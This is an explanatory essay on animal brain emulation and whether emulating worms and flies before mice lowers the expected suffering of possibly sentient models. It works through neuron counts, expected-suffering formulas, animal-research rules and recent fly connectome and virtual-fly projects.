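# Emulating simple animals before complex ones: does the order reduce suffering?

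## What brain emulation is and how it could cause suffering

Whole brain emulation is the proposed technique of copying a nervous system into software in enough detail that the copy works as the original does, and for the same reasons. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole brain emulation*, drew up a roadmap for emulating the human brain after a 2007 workshop at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at the University of Oxford. The benefits they foresaw ranged from a testing ground for neuroscience to backup copies of people. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and nobody has yet produced a complete and faithful emulation of any animal.

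Scientists will probably emulate animal brains before human ones, as Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* notes. If a working copy of an animal's brain can feel what the animal feels, these early experiments could do harm, which would make emulation an animal welfare issue.

### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals, in most animals as brief pulses called spikes. It passes them on at junctions called synapses, where an arriving signal usually releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely to fire (inhibition). A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. It omits how strong each connection is, how readily each neuron fires, and where neuromodulators act. Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine, that change the behaviour of many neurons at once.

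Most of the relevant research uses five species. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies the report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), gives the approximate neuron counts below. The last column is calculated by division.

| Species | Neurons | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (a roundworm about 1 mm long), adult | 300 | – |
| Zebrafish, larva | 100,000 | 330 |
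| Fruit fly, adult | 140,000 | 1.4 |
| Mouse, adult | 70 million | 500 |
| Human, adult | 86 billion | 1,200 |

The zebrafish in the table are larvae aged 5 to 7 days post fertilisation (dpf). The fly figure covers only the brain. In September 2026, Google Research and its partners released a map of a male fly that has 166,000 neurons because it also includes the main nerve cord, according to Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*. The steps between species are uneven. A fish larva and a fly have nervous systems of similar size, but a mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly.

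### The work an emulation requires

Zanichelli and colleagues divide brain emulation into three capabilities: recording brain function, mapping brain structure, and emulation and embodiment (building the model and giving it a body).

Researchers record neural activity in living animals. The most common method for large numbers of cells is calcium imaging, in which researchers add to neurons a molecule that glows when the cell is active, then film the brain through a microscope. They can follow tens of thousands of neurons in a fish larva, but usually at only 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to detect single spikes in many kinds of neuron. Electrodes record spikes to the millisecond but reach far fewer cells. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts cover about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the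 neurons in *C. elegans*. Researchers also use optogenetics, which switches chosen neurons on or off with light, to find out which neurons drive others and which merely fire at the same time.

Mapping a brain destroys it, because technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The estimated cost per neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the original *C. elegans* map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. The images contain little information about the molecules that partly determine a synapse's strength.

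To build the model, programmers write equations for each neuron and connect the neurons according to the connectome. The equations vary in detail. An integrate-and-fire neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the sum crosses a threshold, whereas a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron also simulates the flow of charged particles through channels in the cell's membrane. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes how a group at the University of California, Berkeley ran such a model of the fruit fly brain in 2024. The researchers fed artificial sugar signals into the model's taste neurons and let the activity spread through the wiring of all 140,000 neurons. The resulting firing matched recordings from real flies reasonably well.

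Researchers can embody a brain model by connecting it to a simulated body or a robot. The model's output moves the body, and the movement changes what the model senses next. Researchers can then compare the model's behaviour, as well as its neural activity, with the animal's. Where the model and the animal differ, they revise the model and run it again.

### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues, following Sandberg and Bostrom, distinguish simulation from emulation, though many writers use the words interchangeably. A *simulation* produces the same outputs as the original system when given the same inputs and starting conditions, but it doesn't necessarily reproduce their internal causes. An *emulation* matches the outputs by reproducing those causes at some chosen level of biological detail.

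Their example is a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent something plausible, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The difference between imitation and emulation appears in situations the builders did not fit the model to. This matters for suffering because a model that only matches an animal's outputs could make a virtual body writhe without any counterpart to the processes that make writhing painful in the animal.

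To decide in practice which models count as emulations, the report's authors introduce the term *minimal brain emulation*. On their website, Zanichelli and colleagues set these conditions:

- the model covers approximately all of the brain's neurons;
- an accurate map of the synapses constrains its wiring;
- it distinguishes the various types of cell;
- its neurons are at least point neurons, which treat each cell as a single unit without shape;
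- it runs at the timescale on which neurons spike.

A model that meets all five conditions may still resemble the animal poorly, because the report treats faithfulness separately, as how closely the model's predictions match measurements from the animal. The conditions also allow parts of the brain to be missing. The report calls a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons (the website's threshold is 95 per cent, across 95 per cent of the brain's volume), so a mouse model could lack seven million neurons and still qualify. The list also omits plasticity, the changes in wiring by which animals learn, and neuromodulation. The Asimov Press essay argues that any viable emulation needs both, and adds that no existing model has every component its author considers necessary.

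These omissions matter for welfare because the first models to qualify as emulations will probably be incomplete. The definition does not establish whether an incomplete brain feels less than a complete one or feels something worse.

### Sentience, nociception and expected suffering

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. It does not require self-awareness or thought. Some writers use the word more broadly. Webb, for example, uses it for the capacity "to feel and experience", which includes feelings that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

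Nociception is the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli. When a person touches a hot pan, nociception triggers a reflex that pulls the hand away before they feel any pain. An animal, or a model of one, could in principle have both the detection and the reflex without ever feeling pain. Suffering, by contrast, consists of felt experiences that are bad for the animal having them, and it increases with their intensity and duration.

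Nobody can yet say with confidence which animals are sentient, let alone which computer models are, so any comparison between research plans has to work with probabilities. The standard tool is expected value. Suppose a cyclist owns a bicycle worth £600 and has a 5 per cent chance of losing it to a thief this year. Her expected loss is 5 per cent of £600, or £30. She will in fact lose either £600 or nothing, but £30 is a sensible figure to set against the price of insurance. Expected suffering works in the same way. One takes each possibility, multiplies the suffering it would involve by its probability, and adds the results:

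Expected suffering = (p₁ × S₁) + (p₂ × S₂) + …

Here each *p* is the probability of one possibility, and each *S* is the amount of suffering if that possibility is true. In the simplest case, a model either feels nothing or suffers by some amount *S*, and the sum reduces to *p* × *S*. For example, a hypothetical model might have a 1 per cent chance of being sentient and would suffer one unit per run if it were. A thousand runs give an expected suffering of 10 units, the same as a single run of a model that is certain to suffer 10 units. A project with enough runs can therefore cause significant expected suffering even if its models are unlikely to be sentient. This calculation assumes that the suffering of different species can be measured on a common scale, but there is no agreed unit.

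### Where the suffering could come from

Faulty models are the most direct worry because researchers cannot avoid making them. Recordings of neural activity often don't determine the values of a model's unmeasured quantities, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, so researchers may have to try many settings and keep the ones that work. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, lists the discarding of imperfect emulations during this selection among the field's ethical problems. A discarded model could have been in distress while it ran. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the point more generally in 2003, in a passage that appears in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*. He compared the first conscious machines to human infants scientists had deliberately engineered with cognitive and emotional deficits. He argued that such machines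 would experience their deficits and that no ethics committee would include anyone to speak for them. He assumed that a defective system can be conscious, but some defects might eliminate feeling. A model that goes silent or fires at random is a weaker candidate for distress than one that behaves almost normally.

Other suffering would be deliberate. Researchers might want an emulated mouse so that they can test treatments on it instead of on a living one, including treatments for neurological and psychiatric illness. An emulation used to test treatments for chronic pain would have to reproduce what chronic pain does to a brain, and the more accurately it did so, the stronger the case that it was in pain. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, regards the moral status of animal emulations as uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with that of the original animals.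 According to Live Science, he holds that pinching the tail of an emulated mouse expresses the same cruel impulse as pinching a real one. This objection concerns the experimenter's character, so it would apply even if the emulation felt nothing. He also says people ought to avoid inflicting suffering on an emulated brain if it can suffer. His suggested remedies include virtual painkillers for virtual mice.

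A third danger is that an emulation's simulated body or surroundings could be inadequate. A brain normally receives signals from muscles, skin and gut, and an emulation that received none, or only garbled ones, might be in a condition that no healthy animal experiences. Sandberg has also raised the possibility that virtual environments would be too boring for their inhabitants. These concerns have a practical basis, since Zanichelli and colleagues report that modellers do not yet routinely connect their models to bodies and interactive environments. The inhabitants could do nothing to improve their situation, and the philosopher Chomanski treats this kind of vulnerability as an ethical issue in its own right.

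Copying could multiply any of these harms. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, drawing on earlier work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, note that digital minds could outnumber humans in a short time, and that fast hardware might run many lifetimes of experience in a few hours. Existing hardware is far too slow to do this with large brains. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a greatly simplified model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120th of natural speed. A single processor can run a nervous system the size of an insect's, so mass copying is currently realistic only for the smallest animals.

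Within weeks of the release of the male fly's connectome, which anyone can download for free, hobbyists had published hundreds of programs that use it, including one that connects a fly model to the video game *Super Mario 64*. Webb thinks the connectome is unlikely to be sentient but still reports "a nagging feeling of wrongness". The neuroscientist Mineault (2026) rejects the alarm in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, writing that nobody has uploaded a fly and that these virtual brains are not conscious. Most of the programs whose code he could find have no full loop from sensation to movement. In the best-known program, a fly model plays a rhythm game. Its creator has told others that the model was overtrained on a single song and makes little use of what it sees. Mineault's technical points show that such programs fall well short of emulation, but they are less reassuring about later models,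 which would spread just as easily.

Researchers already tend to begin with small animals, mostly for practical reasons. The online magazine Inverse reported that Sandberg expected the earliest attempts to use animals with well-charted nervous systems, such as pond snails and fruit flies, followed by mice. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend perfecting emulations of worms, flies and fish larvae to learn which biological details matter before anyone pays for a mammal emulation. Their report does not discuss ethics. A welfare argument for the same order has to show that the faulty runs, painful experiments, deprived bodies and copies add up to less expected suffering when the work starts with a worm than when it starts with a mouse.

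## The argument for ascending order, premise by premise

The welfare argument for starting with simple animals has no standard version. Philosophers' warnings about artificial suffering, the rules for laboratory animals and the plans of emulation researchers each supply part of it. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. An emulation of an animal may be able to suffer.
2. Animals with simpler nervous systems are less likely to be sentient than animals with complex ones, or can suffer less if they are.
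3. The earliest runs contain the most errors, and errors can cause suffering.
4. What researchers learn from emulating simple animals reduces the errors they make with complex ones.
5. The simple-animal stages add less suffering than they prevent.

Therefore, emulating animals in ascending order causes less expected suffering than starting with a mammal.

The conclusion compares two plans that both end with emulated mammals, but doesn't show that either is acceptable. Some philosophers reject both. Chomanski (2022) reports in *Sims and Vulnerability* that Metzinger wants an outright ban on research into artificial consciousness, while John Basl proposes milder precautions.

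### What each premise requires

The argument requires only a real probability that emulations can suffer, because even unlikely suffering adds to expected suffering. If emulations could not suffer at all, changing the order could not reduce their suffering. For practical purposes, Sandberg goes further and advises assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original animal, as quoted in MercatorNet.

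Simpler animals might be less likely to be sentient, or they might be just as likely to be sentient but feel less intensely. Either would be enough for the argument. If neither were true, a fly run would involve as much expected suffering as a similar mouse run, and the fly stage would have to prevent more than one mouse run for every fly run to reduce expected suffering. The claim is about animals and may not hold for their emulations. Even if a fly is less likely to be sentient than a mouse, a faithful emulation of a fly could be more likely to be sentient than a crude emulation of a mouse.

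The claim about early errors assumes that errors are concentrated at the start of the whole field and that they cause suffering. Chomanski reports a further worry that researchers might fail to stop this suffering because they could not tell when a system had become conscious. But errors may also become more common at the start of each stage, since every species has its own unmeasured quantities. In that case, the mouse stage would begin with many errors even after work on simpler animals. Errors are also only one source of harm. An emulated mouse in a study of chronic pain would suffer because the model worked, and practice on flies would not prevent that.

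Early errors are especially troubling in human emulations. Researchers can delete a faulty fly model, but Sandberg, quoted by the bioethics site BioEdge, argues that if it is wrong to pull the plug on a human patient, it is wrong to do so to an emulation in the same condition. Flawed human emulations could then accumulate as "patients" who need significant resources and have no realistic prospect of a cure. This is a good reason to practise on animals before people, but it isn't a reason to emulate flies before mice.

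The argument fails if nothing that researchers learn from simple animals helps with complex ones, because the mammal stage would then need as many faulty runs as before, and the small-animal runs would add to the total. Some lessons should transfer, such as how to write reliable software for building and testing models, but others may not. Sandberg and Bostrom treat the emulation of a mouse or rat as the test of whether the approach can handle mammalian neuroanatomy, so on their plan success with an insect would not settle that question. Researchers can see that an emulated fly walks badly, but they may be unable to see that it is in distress. They would therefore learn to remove the errors that spoil its behaviour, which may not be the ones that make it suffer.

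Even if all of these claims are true, ascending order could still cause more suffering, because a million slightly bad fly runs might prevent only a handful of very bad mouse runs. The final premise rules this out. It is the only premise that compares quantities, and if it is false, the conclusion is false too.

The argument also depends on the premise that the same mammal emulations will follow in either case. Collins (2018), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, gives a reason to doubt this. He recommends emulating insects partly because success would show that brain emulation is possible, and people might then no longer consider mammalian and human emulation too ambitious to fund. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly expect major investors to want solid demonstrations of the key technologies. If a working fly emulation leads to mouse emulations that nobody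 would otherwise have built, the suffering in those mouse emulations counts against ascending order.

Other laboratories may not follow the order. Brunton and Abe (2026) describe virtual animals as a rapidly growing field of academic and industrial research. If one laboratory postpones emulating a mouse until it has learned from emulating flies, but a competitor goes ahead, the delay will prevent few mouse runs.

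### The expected suffering of a stage

To test the final premise, one needs an estimate of the expected suffering in each stage. For a single stage it is:

Expected suffering = *N* × *t* × *p* × *q* × *w* × *d*

- *N* is the number of runs.
- *t* is the average time that a model would experience in one run.
- *p* is the probability that the species is sentient.
- *q* is the probability that the emulation is sentient if the animal is.
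- *w* is the intensity of the suffering, on a scale common to all species.
- *d* is the share of the experienced time spent suffering.

Suppose the fly stage consists of 10,000 one-hour runs, and an emulated fly, if sentient, would suffer for half of that time at a twentieth of the intensity of a mouse's worst suffering. The stage would then involve 5,000 hours of suffering, equivalent to 250 hours at the mouse's worst. If flies have a 10 per cent chance of being sentient, and an emulation of a sentient fly has a 20 per cent chance of being sentient too, the expected total is 250 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 5 hours.

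Experienced time is different from computing time. If experience keeps pace with the simulated brain, a model running at 1/120th of natural speed has only one minute of experience in two hours of computing, and a model running faster than the animal has more than two hours.

The formula treats intensity and duration as interchangeable, so twenty hours of mild distress count the same as one hour of distress twenty times as bad. People who think extreme pain is worse than any amount of mild discomfort would reject this step. If flies can feel only mild discomfort, these people would have a stronger reason to start with flies.

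Averages can also mislead when the quantities vary together. Suppose that in half the runs the neurons fire at random, and these runs have no chance of being sentient, though they would be in constant distress if they were. The other half are accurate, possibly sentient and comfortable. The expected suffering is zero, but multiplying the average *q* by the average *d* gives a positive number. Calculating the expected suffering for each type of run separately and adding the results avoids this error.

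The formula leaves out the possibility that an emulation is sentient when the animal is not, and it leaves out the living animals that researchers use to build and check their models. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg has pointed out that simulations cannot replace animal tests until they are accurate, and that making them accurate will probably require animal tests. A full comparison of two research plans would include the suffering of those animals under each plan.

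### The break-even condition

Let *s* be the expected suffering of one run, which is *t* × *p* × *q* × *w* × *d* for the species in question. Suppose that researchers who start with mice need *M* mouse runs, and that researchers who first complete *N* fly runs need a smaller number, *M′*. The two plans then involve:

Mouse first: *M* × *s*(mouse)

Fly first: *N* × *s*(fly) + *M′* × *s*(mouse)

Subtracting *M′* × *s*(mouse) from both sides shows that the fly-first plan involves less expected suffering only if

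*N* × *s*(fly) < (*M* − *M′*) × *s*(mouse)

The left side is the suffering that the fly stage adds, and the right side is the suffering of the mouse runs it prevents. For example:

If a fly run involves a thousandth of a mouse run's expected suffering, a million fly runs involve as much as a thousand mouse runs. A fly stage of that size therefore lowers expected suffering only if it prevents more than a thousand mouse runs.

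An emulated fly would have a thousandth of the expected suffering of an emulated mouse if flies were a tenth as likely to be sentient and felt suffering a hundredth as intensely, with everything else equal. Both figures are hypothetical, and estimates of each are disputed. Any quantity that is the same for both species cancels out of the comparison. Someone who thinks software has only a one in a million chance of being sentient, whatever animal it copies, should therefore prefer the same order as someone who thinks the chance is one in two, but will think the choice matters less.

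The condition also caps the number of fly runs, because a fly stage cannot prevent more mouse runs than would otherwise have happened. If researchers starting with mice would have needed only 800 runs, a million fly runs at this ratio would cause more suffering than they prevented, even if they taught researchers to build a perfect mouse emulation on the first attempt. Small brains take little compute to emulate, so a large number of fly runs is a realistic concern.

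The calculation so far covers only the fly stage's effect on the number of mouse runs, but the stage would probably change their quality too. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg said that electrical activity unlike the real animal's would suggest that an emulation was not close to the original. He thought an emulation having the equivalent of an epileptic seizure would probably not be conscious, though he found that case more worrying. Crude mouse models might therefore have little chance of being sentient, and lessons from flies would make the first mouse models less crude.

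Suppose researchers who start with mice need 1,000 mouse runs, each with a 10 per cent chance of being sentient, while those who start with flies need only 300 runs of a better mouse model, each with a 50 per cent chance. Starting with flies then raises the expected number of sentient mouse runs from 100 to 150. For ascending order to reduce expected suffering in the mouse stage, even without counting the flies, the share of time that sentient mouse runs spent suffering would have to fall by more than a third, with the other quantities unchanged.

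In a longer sequence of species, researchers need to check separately whether each stage prevents more suffering than it adds. Suppose a worm stage adds 1 unit of suffering and prevents 5 later, while a fish stage adds 10 and prevents 8. Together they add 11 and prevent 13, so the sequence lowers expected suffering, but skipping the fish would lower it further if each stage's reduction doesn't depend on the other. The same check applies to the length of a stage, since the first thousand fly runs may expose major software mistakes while the last thousand expose hardly any. If a fly run involves a thousandth as much suffering as a mouse run, researchers concerned only with suffering should stop when another thousand fly runs would prevent less than one mouse run.

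### The precedent in animal research

Animal research already has principles for reducing harm and for choosing between species. William Russell and Rex Burch proposed the three Rs in *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique* (1959). *The Interests of Digital Minds* (Bostrom 2018) summarises their present meaning. Replacement means preferring methods that avoid using animals. Reduction means getting comparable information from fewer animals. Refinement means limiting animals' pain and distress and improving their welfare, for instance with painkillers and suitable housing. Bostrom suggests something like the three Rs should perhaps guide research on some digital creatures. He also warns that digital minds may differ from animal minds in many ways, so the same rules may not suit both.

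An experiment on an emulated mouse uses no live mouse, so emulation is a form of replacement and looks like a clear improvement under the three Rs. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a summary of a talk by Sandberg, raises the objection that an experiment too painful for a real animal may also be too painful for its emulation.

Some guidelines distinguish absolute replacement, which uses no animals, from relative replacement, which substitutes a species that people consider less sentient. A laboratory that tests a drug on fruit flies instead of mice practises relative replacement. Article 13 of Directive 2010/63, the European Union's law on the use of animals in science, contains a related rule. When researchers can choose between procedures, they must select those that best meet three requirements: using the fewest animals, using animals with the lowest capacity to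 experience pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm, and causing the least of these harms. The procedures should also be the most likely to provide satisfactory results.

Article 13 supports the idea that species matters, but its support for ascending order is weaker. Under the directive, researchers use a less sentient animal instead of a more sentient one, whereas under ascending order they emulate the fly and then the mouse. The fly stage is an extra procedure, and only the mouse runs it prevents could justify it. Relative replacement would apply more directly if a fly emulation could answer the scientific question and nobody had to emulate the mouse.

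The rule requires researchers to know which animals have the lowest capacity to suffer, but it doesn't rank them. Without good evidence, an ethics committee may judge capacity by how closely a species resembles humans. The requirements to use few animals and to use those with the lowest capacity can also conflict. If an experiment needs either ten mice or a thousand fish larvae, choosing mice means using fewer animals, though each larva may suffer less. Article 13 gives no way to weigh one requirement against the other. The break-even condition does, through the ratio *s*(fly)/*s*(mouse), but the value of that ratio is uncertain.

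How much an animal suffers also depends on its care, not only on its capacity for suffering. Veterinary staff can often recognise pain in a mouse and treat it, but they have much less idea what pain would look like in a worm, or what would relieve it. A mildly sentient animal whose distress goes unnoticed for its whole life could suffer more than a mouse with good care. The directive partly answers this objection by also requiring researchers to choose the procedure that causes the least harm, but they can apply this only to harm they recognise.

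Another problem is that existing rules on animal research don't cover flies or worms. The directive protects live vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, and Bostrom notes that licensing in the United Kingdom covers the same animals. Ars Technica infers that an emulated worm or insect will cause little concern about its legal and moral status, because even the strictest laboratory standards place few restrictions on work with invertebrates. A researcher who extended the existing rules to software would count a million fly runs as harmless, even though in the example above they carried as much expected suffering as a thousand mouse runs.

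### Scientific and welfare reasons for starting small

Most of the published reasons for starting with small animals concern cost and feasibility. Asimov Press cites a 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust on mapping the mouse connectome. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years, and human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion. Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* explains that scientists seeking a proof of concept had to use simpler organisms because larger brains exceed the available computing power. Researchers quoted in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* see a series of increasingly complex species as a way to gauge progress.

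Sandberg and Bostrom describe the order in the most detail. Their milestones begin with an organism such as *C. elegans*, whose nervous system has a fixed set of cells. A snail or insect comes next, to test whether an emulation can reproduce appropriate behaviour. If the animal had learned something before researchers scanned its brain, they could check whether the emulation remembered it. Mice or rats follow, then larger mammals, and finally humans. Emulating larger mammals would show how well individuality, memory and skills survive, and would let researchers investigate safety concerns.

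The roadmap's reasons for this order are scientific. Small brains would let researchers prove their techniques before scaling them up, and would need far less computing power. The roadmap estimates that a mouse emulation would become affordable 11 to 19 years before a human one at the same level of detail. It also allows exceptions to strict ascending order, suggesting that the first emulated organism might be a more complex invertebrate than the worm, because the worm's small neurons are difficult to record from. The workshop behind the roadmap avoided ethical questions.

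Sandberg's 2014 paper discusses the ethics of emulation, but its principle of analogy concerns how to treat an emulation once it exists, not whether to emulate a fly before a mouse. The articles in Ars Technica and Live Science present the order as a forecast, not as a way to reduce suffering. Ars Technica explains that animal brains will come first because they are smaller, less complex and more available than human ones.

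Some writers come closer to a welfare reason by treating the early stages as practice in ethics. Bostrom urges people to start working out how to be fair to digital minds while artificial agents are still primitive. Collins sees insect emulation as an early opportunity to develop guidelines for emulated minds. Ars Technica suggests that compassion towards emulated animals would be useful practice for the harder questions that human emulations will raise. If this works, mouse emulations would suffer less because researchers had learned to care for them, even if the models contained just as many errors. Practice could also have the opposite effect, because researchers who spend a decade deleting fly models without considering their welfare may come to treat mouse models the same way.

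As long as cost forces everyone to start with small animals, the welfare argument has little effect on where they start. It has more effect on how long they stay with those animals and how many emulations they run. A modeller with a cheap fly emulation has good scientific reasons to run it millions of times, but someone trying to minimise suffering has to count the possible suffering in each run. If mapping a mouse became cheap, the scientific case for waiting would weaken, but the welfare case would not.

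The modelling and welfare arguments can even favour different species. Collins recommends insects because their behaviour is so complex for their brain size, citing honeybees that count, remember for months and tell one another where to find food. Carboncopies describes growing interest in *Megaphragma viggianii*, a parasitoid wasp about 200 micrometres long that also behaves in complex ways. Complex behaviour from a tiny nervous system is ideal for a modeller but a drawback for the welfare argument, because people cite such behaviour as part of the evidence for sentience. A plan designed only to limit suffering in the early stages would choose the animals with the simplest behaviour, and emulating them may reveal the least about mammals.

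## The order in which brains have actually been mapped and simulated

Researchers have completed wiring maps of simpler brains before more complex ones. They mapped a worm in 1986, a fly larva in 2023 and an adult fly in 2024. The map of a fish larva is unfinished, and maps of mammal brains cover only fragments. Simulations have not followed this order. Researchers ran simplified models of mammalian cortex with more than a billion neurons fifteen years before anyone simulated a whole fly brain. Projects on worms, flies, fish, mice and humans are now running at the same time.

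### The worm

*C. elegans* was a natural first choice because it has few neurons and their arrangement differs little from one worm to the next. In the 1970s, John White and his colleagues tried to trace the neurons with a computer that had 64 kilobytes of memory. It wasn't powerful enough, so they traced each neuron by hand on printed electron micrographs with coloured pens. The project took 15 years. Their 1986 diagram contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that let current flow directly between cells. The diagram combines parts of five animals, so it probably matches no single worm exactly. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten connectomes of individual worms since then. As many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

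OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011, is one of the most comprehensive attempts to turn the diagram into a working animal. Its contributors model the worm at every level from ion channels to muscles. Electrical recordings exist for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the contributors borrow values from other species. The virtual worm can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals travel from the neurons to the body but not back. The model also doesn't reproduce how real worms follow chemical trails, seek a preferred temperature or learn.

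In 2024, Zhao and colleagues closed this loop in a model called BAAIWorm, in which a simulated worm senses a chemical in its surroundings and zigzags towards the source. The model includes 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two micrometres long, and a body with 96 muscles. The researchers checked five representative neurons against electrical recordings and set the others according to their function. When they removed the model's synapses or gap junctions, the normal pattern of activity broke down and the worm had trouble moving forward. This is good evidence that the simulated wiring helps to produce the movement. But BAAIWorm, one of the most advanced worm models, came 38 years after the wiring diagram and still omitted more than half of the neurons and reproduced only one behaviour.

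Other researchers have tried to predict the worm's neural activity without modeling its biology. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what each neuron would do next. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. The team's scaling trend suggests that extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. These networks simulate the worm but do not emulate it. Haspel and colleagues proposed in 2023 to study the causes of the worm's neural activity directly, by stimulating neurons in living worms and measuring how each neuron responds to the others. They expect this to take thousands of hours of experiments.

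### The fruit fly

The adult fly has the largest brain that researchers have mapped completely. A team photographed a complete female brain in 2018, but tracing a neuron through the images took a person 11 hours on average, and the team traced only 120. FlyWire, a consortium led by Mala Murthy and Sebastian Seung at Princeton University, used software for most of the tracing, which reduced the human work to 19 minutes per neuron, or 33 person-years in total. The map it published in 2024 contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses.

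Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley used this map to build the whole-brain model that responds to artificial sugar signals. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in a Russian science newspaper, separates what the researchers measured from what they assumed. The map showed which neurons connect and by how many synapses. Other software had predicted from the images which chemical each synapse releases, and hence whether it excites or inhibits. The researchers gave every neuron the same firing threshold and response time because nobody can measure these in each cell.

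Shiu's team adjusted only one number to fit the data, the overall strength of a synapse. They set it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second drove MN9, a motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube), to about 80 per cent of its maximum firing rate. The model's neurons stay silent unless something stimulates them, unlike those in a living brain. The model also has no gap junctions and almost no neuromodulation. Even so, Zanichelli and colleagues report that its predictions were right in 91 per cent of 164 experimental tests. In some of these tests, researchers took living flies and used light to activate the neurons that the model had identified.

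The model comes close to the definition of a minimal brain emulation. It includes more than 127,400 neurons, about 91 per cent of the map, which is above the report's 90 per cent threshold but below the website's 95 per cent. It is weakest on cell types, because it distinguishes only between excitatory and inhibitory neurons. No earlier model of an animal with such varied behaviour came as close. Two models from 2019 and 2022 covered about 15 per cent of the fly's neurons, and most of their connections were estimated from how close the cells were to each other.

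FlyWire maps the fly's brain but not its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, which controls the legs and wings. In June 2026, a team led from Harvard and Princeton published the first map to join the two, with about 160,000 neurons. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*, local circuits near the moving parts control many of the fly's behaviours, and the brain has no single command centre. A model of the brain alone therefore lacks much of what controls a fly's movement.

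A map of a male fly followed in September 2026, when Google Research announced it in *A connectomics milestone*, though a version had been available since 2025. Biologists at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia and computer scientists at Google spent about four years on it. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reports that they intend to use the same techniques on vertebrates such as mice.

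### The dispute over Eon's virtual fly

On 7 March 2026, the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The company described this as the first brain upload with multiple behaviours, and the next day it announced "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), appeared on 10 March and is far more cautious.

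Eon combined components that other scientists had already published. The brain is Shiu's model, and Shiu himself worked on the project. A separate model by Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) covers the visual system. The body, NeuroMechFly, has 87 joints and comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly. The program alternates between brain and body every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world stimulate sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
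2. Activity spreads through the brain model.
3. The program reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and translates their activity into instructions such as "turn", "walk faster" or "groom".
4. Controllers in the body model carry out the instructions. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle begins again.

The company lists the limits of this system itself:

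- The neurons have no shape, and the model omits most of their electrical variety.
- Learning, hunger, hormones and other internal states are largely missing, so the virtual fly responds to sugar in the same way whether or not a real fly would be full.
- A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and the program uses a handful.
- The team chose by hand how strongly a descending neuron's activity affects the body, and calls some of these choices somewhat arbitrary.
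- Activity in the visual system is "decorative", because it has little effect on what the fly does.
- The 15-millisecond step may be too slow for some behaviours.

Eon adds that the results don't prove that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does. In its simulations of the brain without a body, stimulating the neurons that detect an approaching object activates the neurons for escape, but the simulated fly with a body cannot yet flee.

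Many neuroscientists objected to the word "upload", and some accused Eon of misleading the public. Their main technical complaint is that the brain model selects behaviours but doesn't produce them. When the virtual fly walks, the brain model supplies little more than a speed and a direction. A controller already trained to imitate real flies moves the six legs, which thousands of neurons in the nerve cord do in a living fly. A program with three rules (groom when dusty, eat when there is sugar, otherwise walk) could produce a very similar video, so the demonstration can't show how much the connectome contributes.

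Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, has replied that uploading comes in degrees. Critics answer that Shiu's model, and any other model built on real wiring, would then count as a partial upload, so the word would no longer distinguish a copied animal from an ordinary scientific model. The critics' argument is stronger. Eon's own account supports nearly all of their technical points, and the company's real achievement was to connect a whole-brain model to a body so that each affects the other. For anyone concerned about the virtual fly's welfare, its lifelike movements are weak evidence about what is happening in its brain model, because most of the detail in those movements comes from outside that model.

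### Zebrafish larvae

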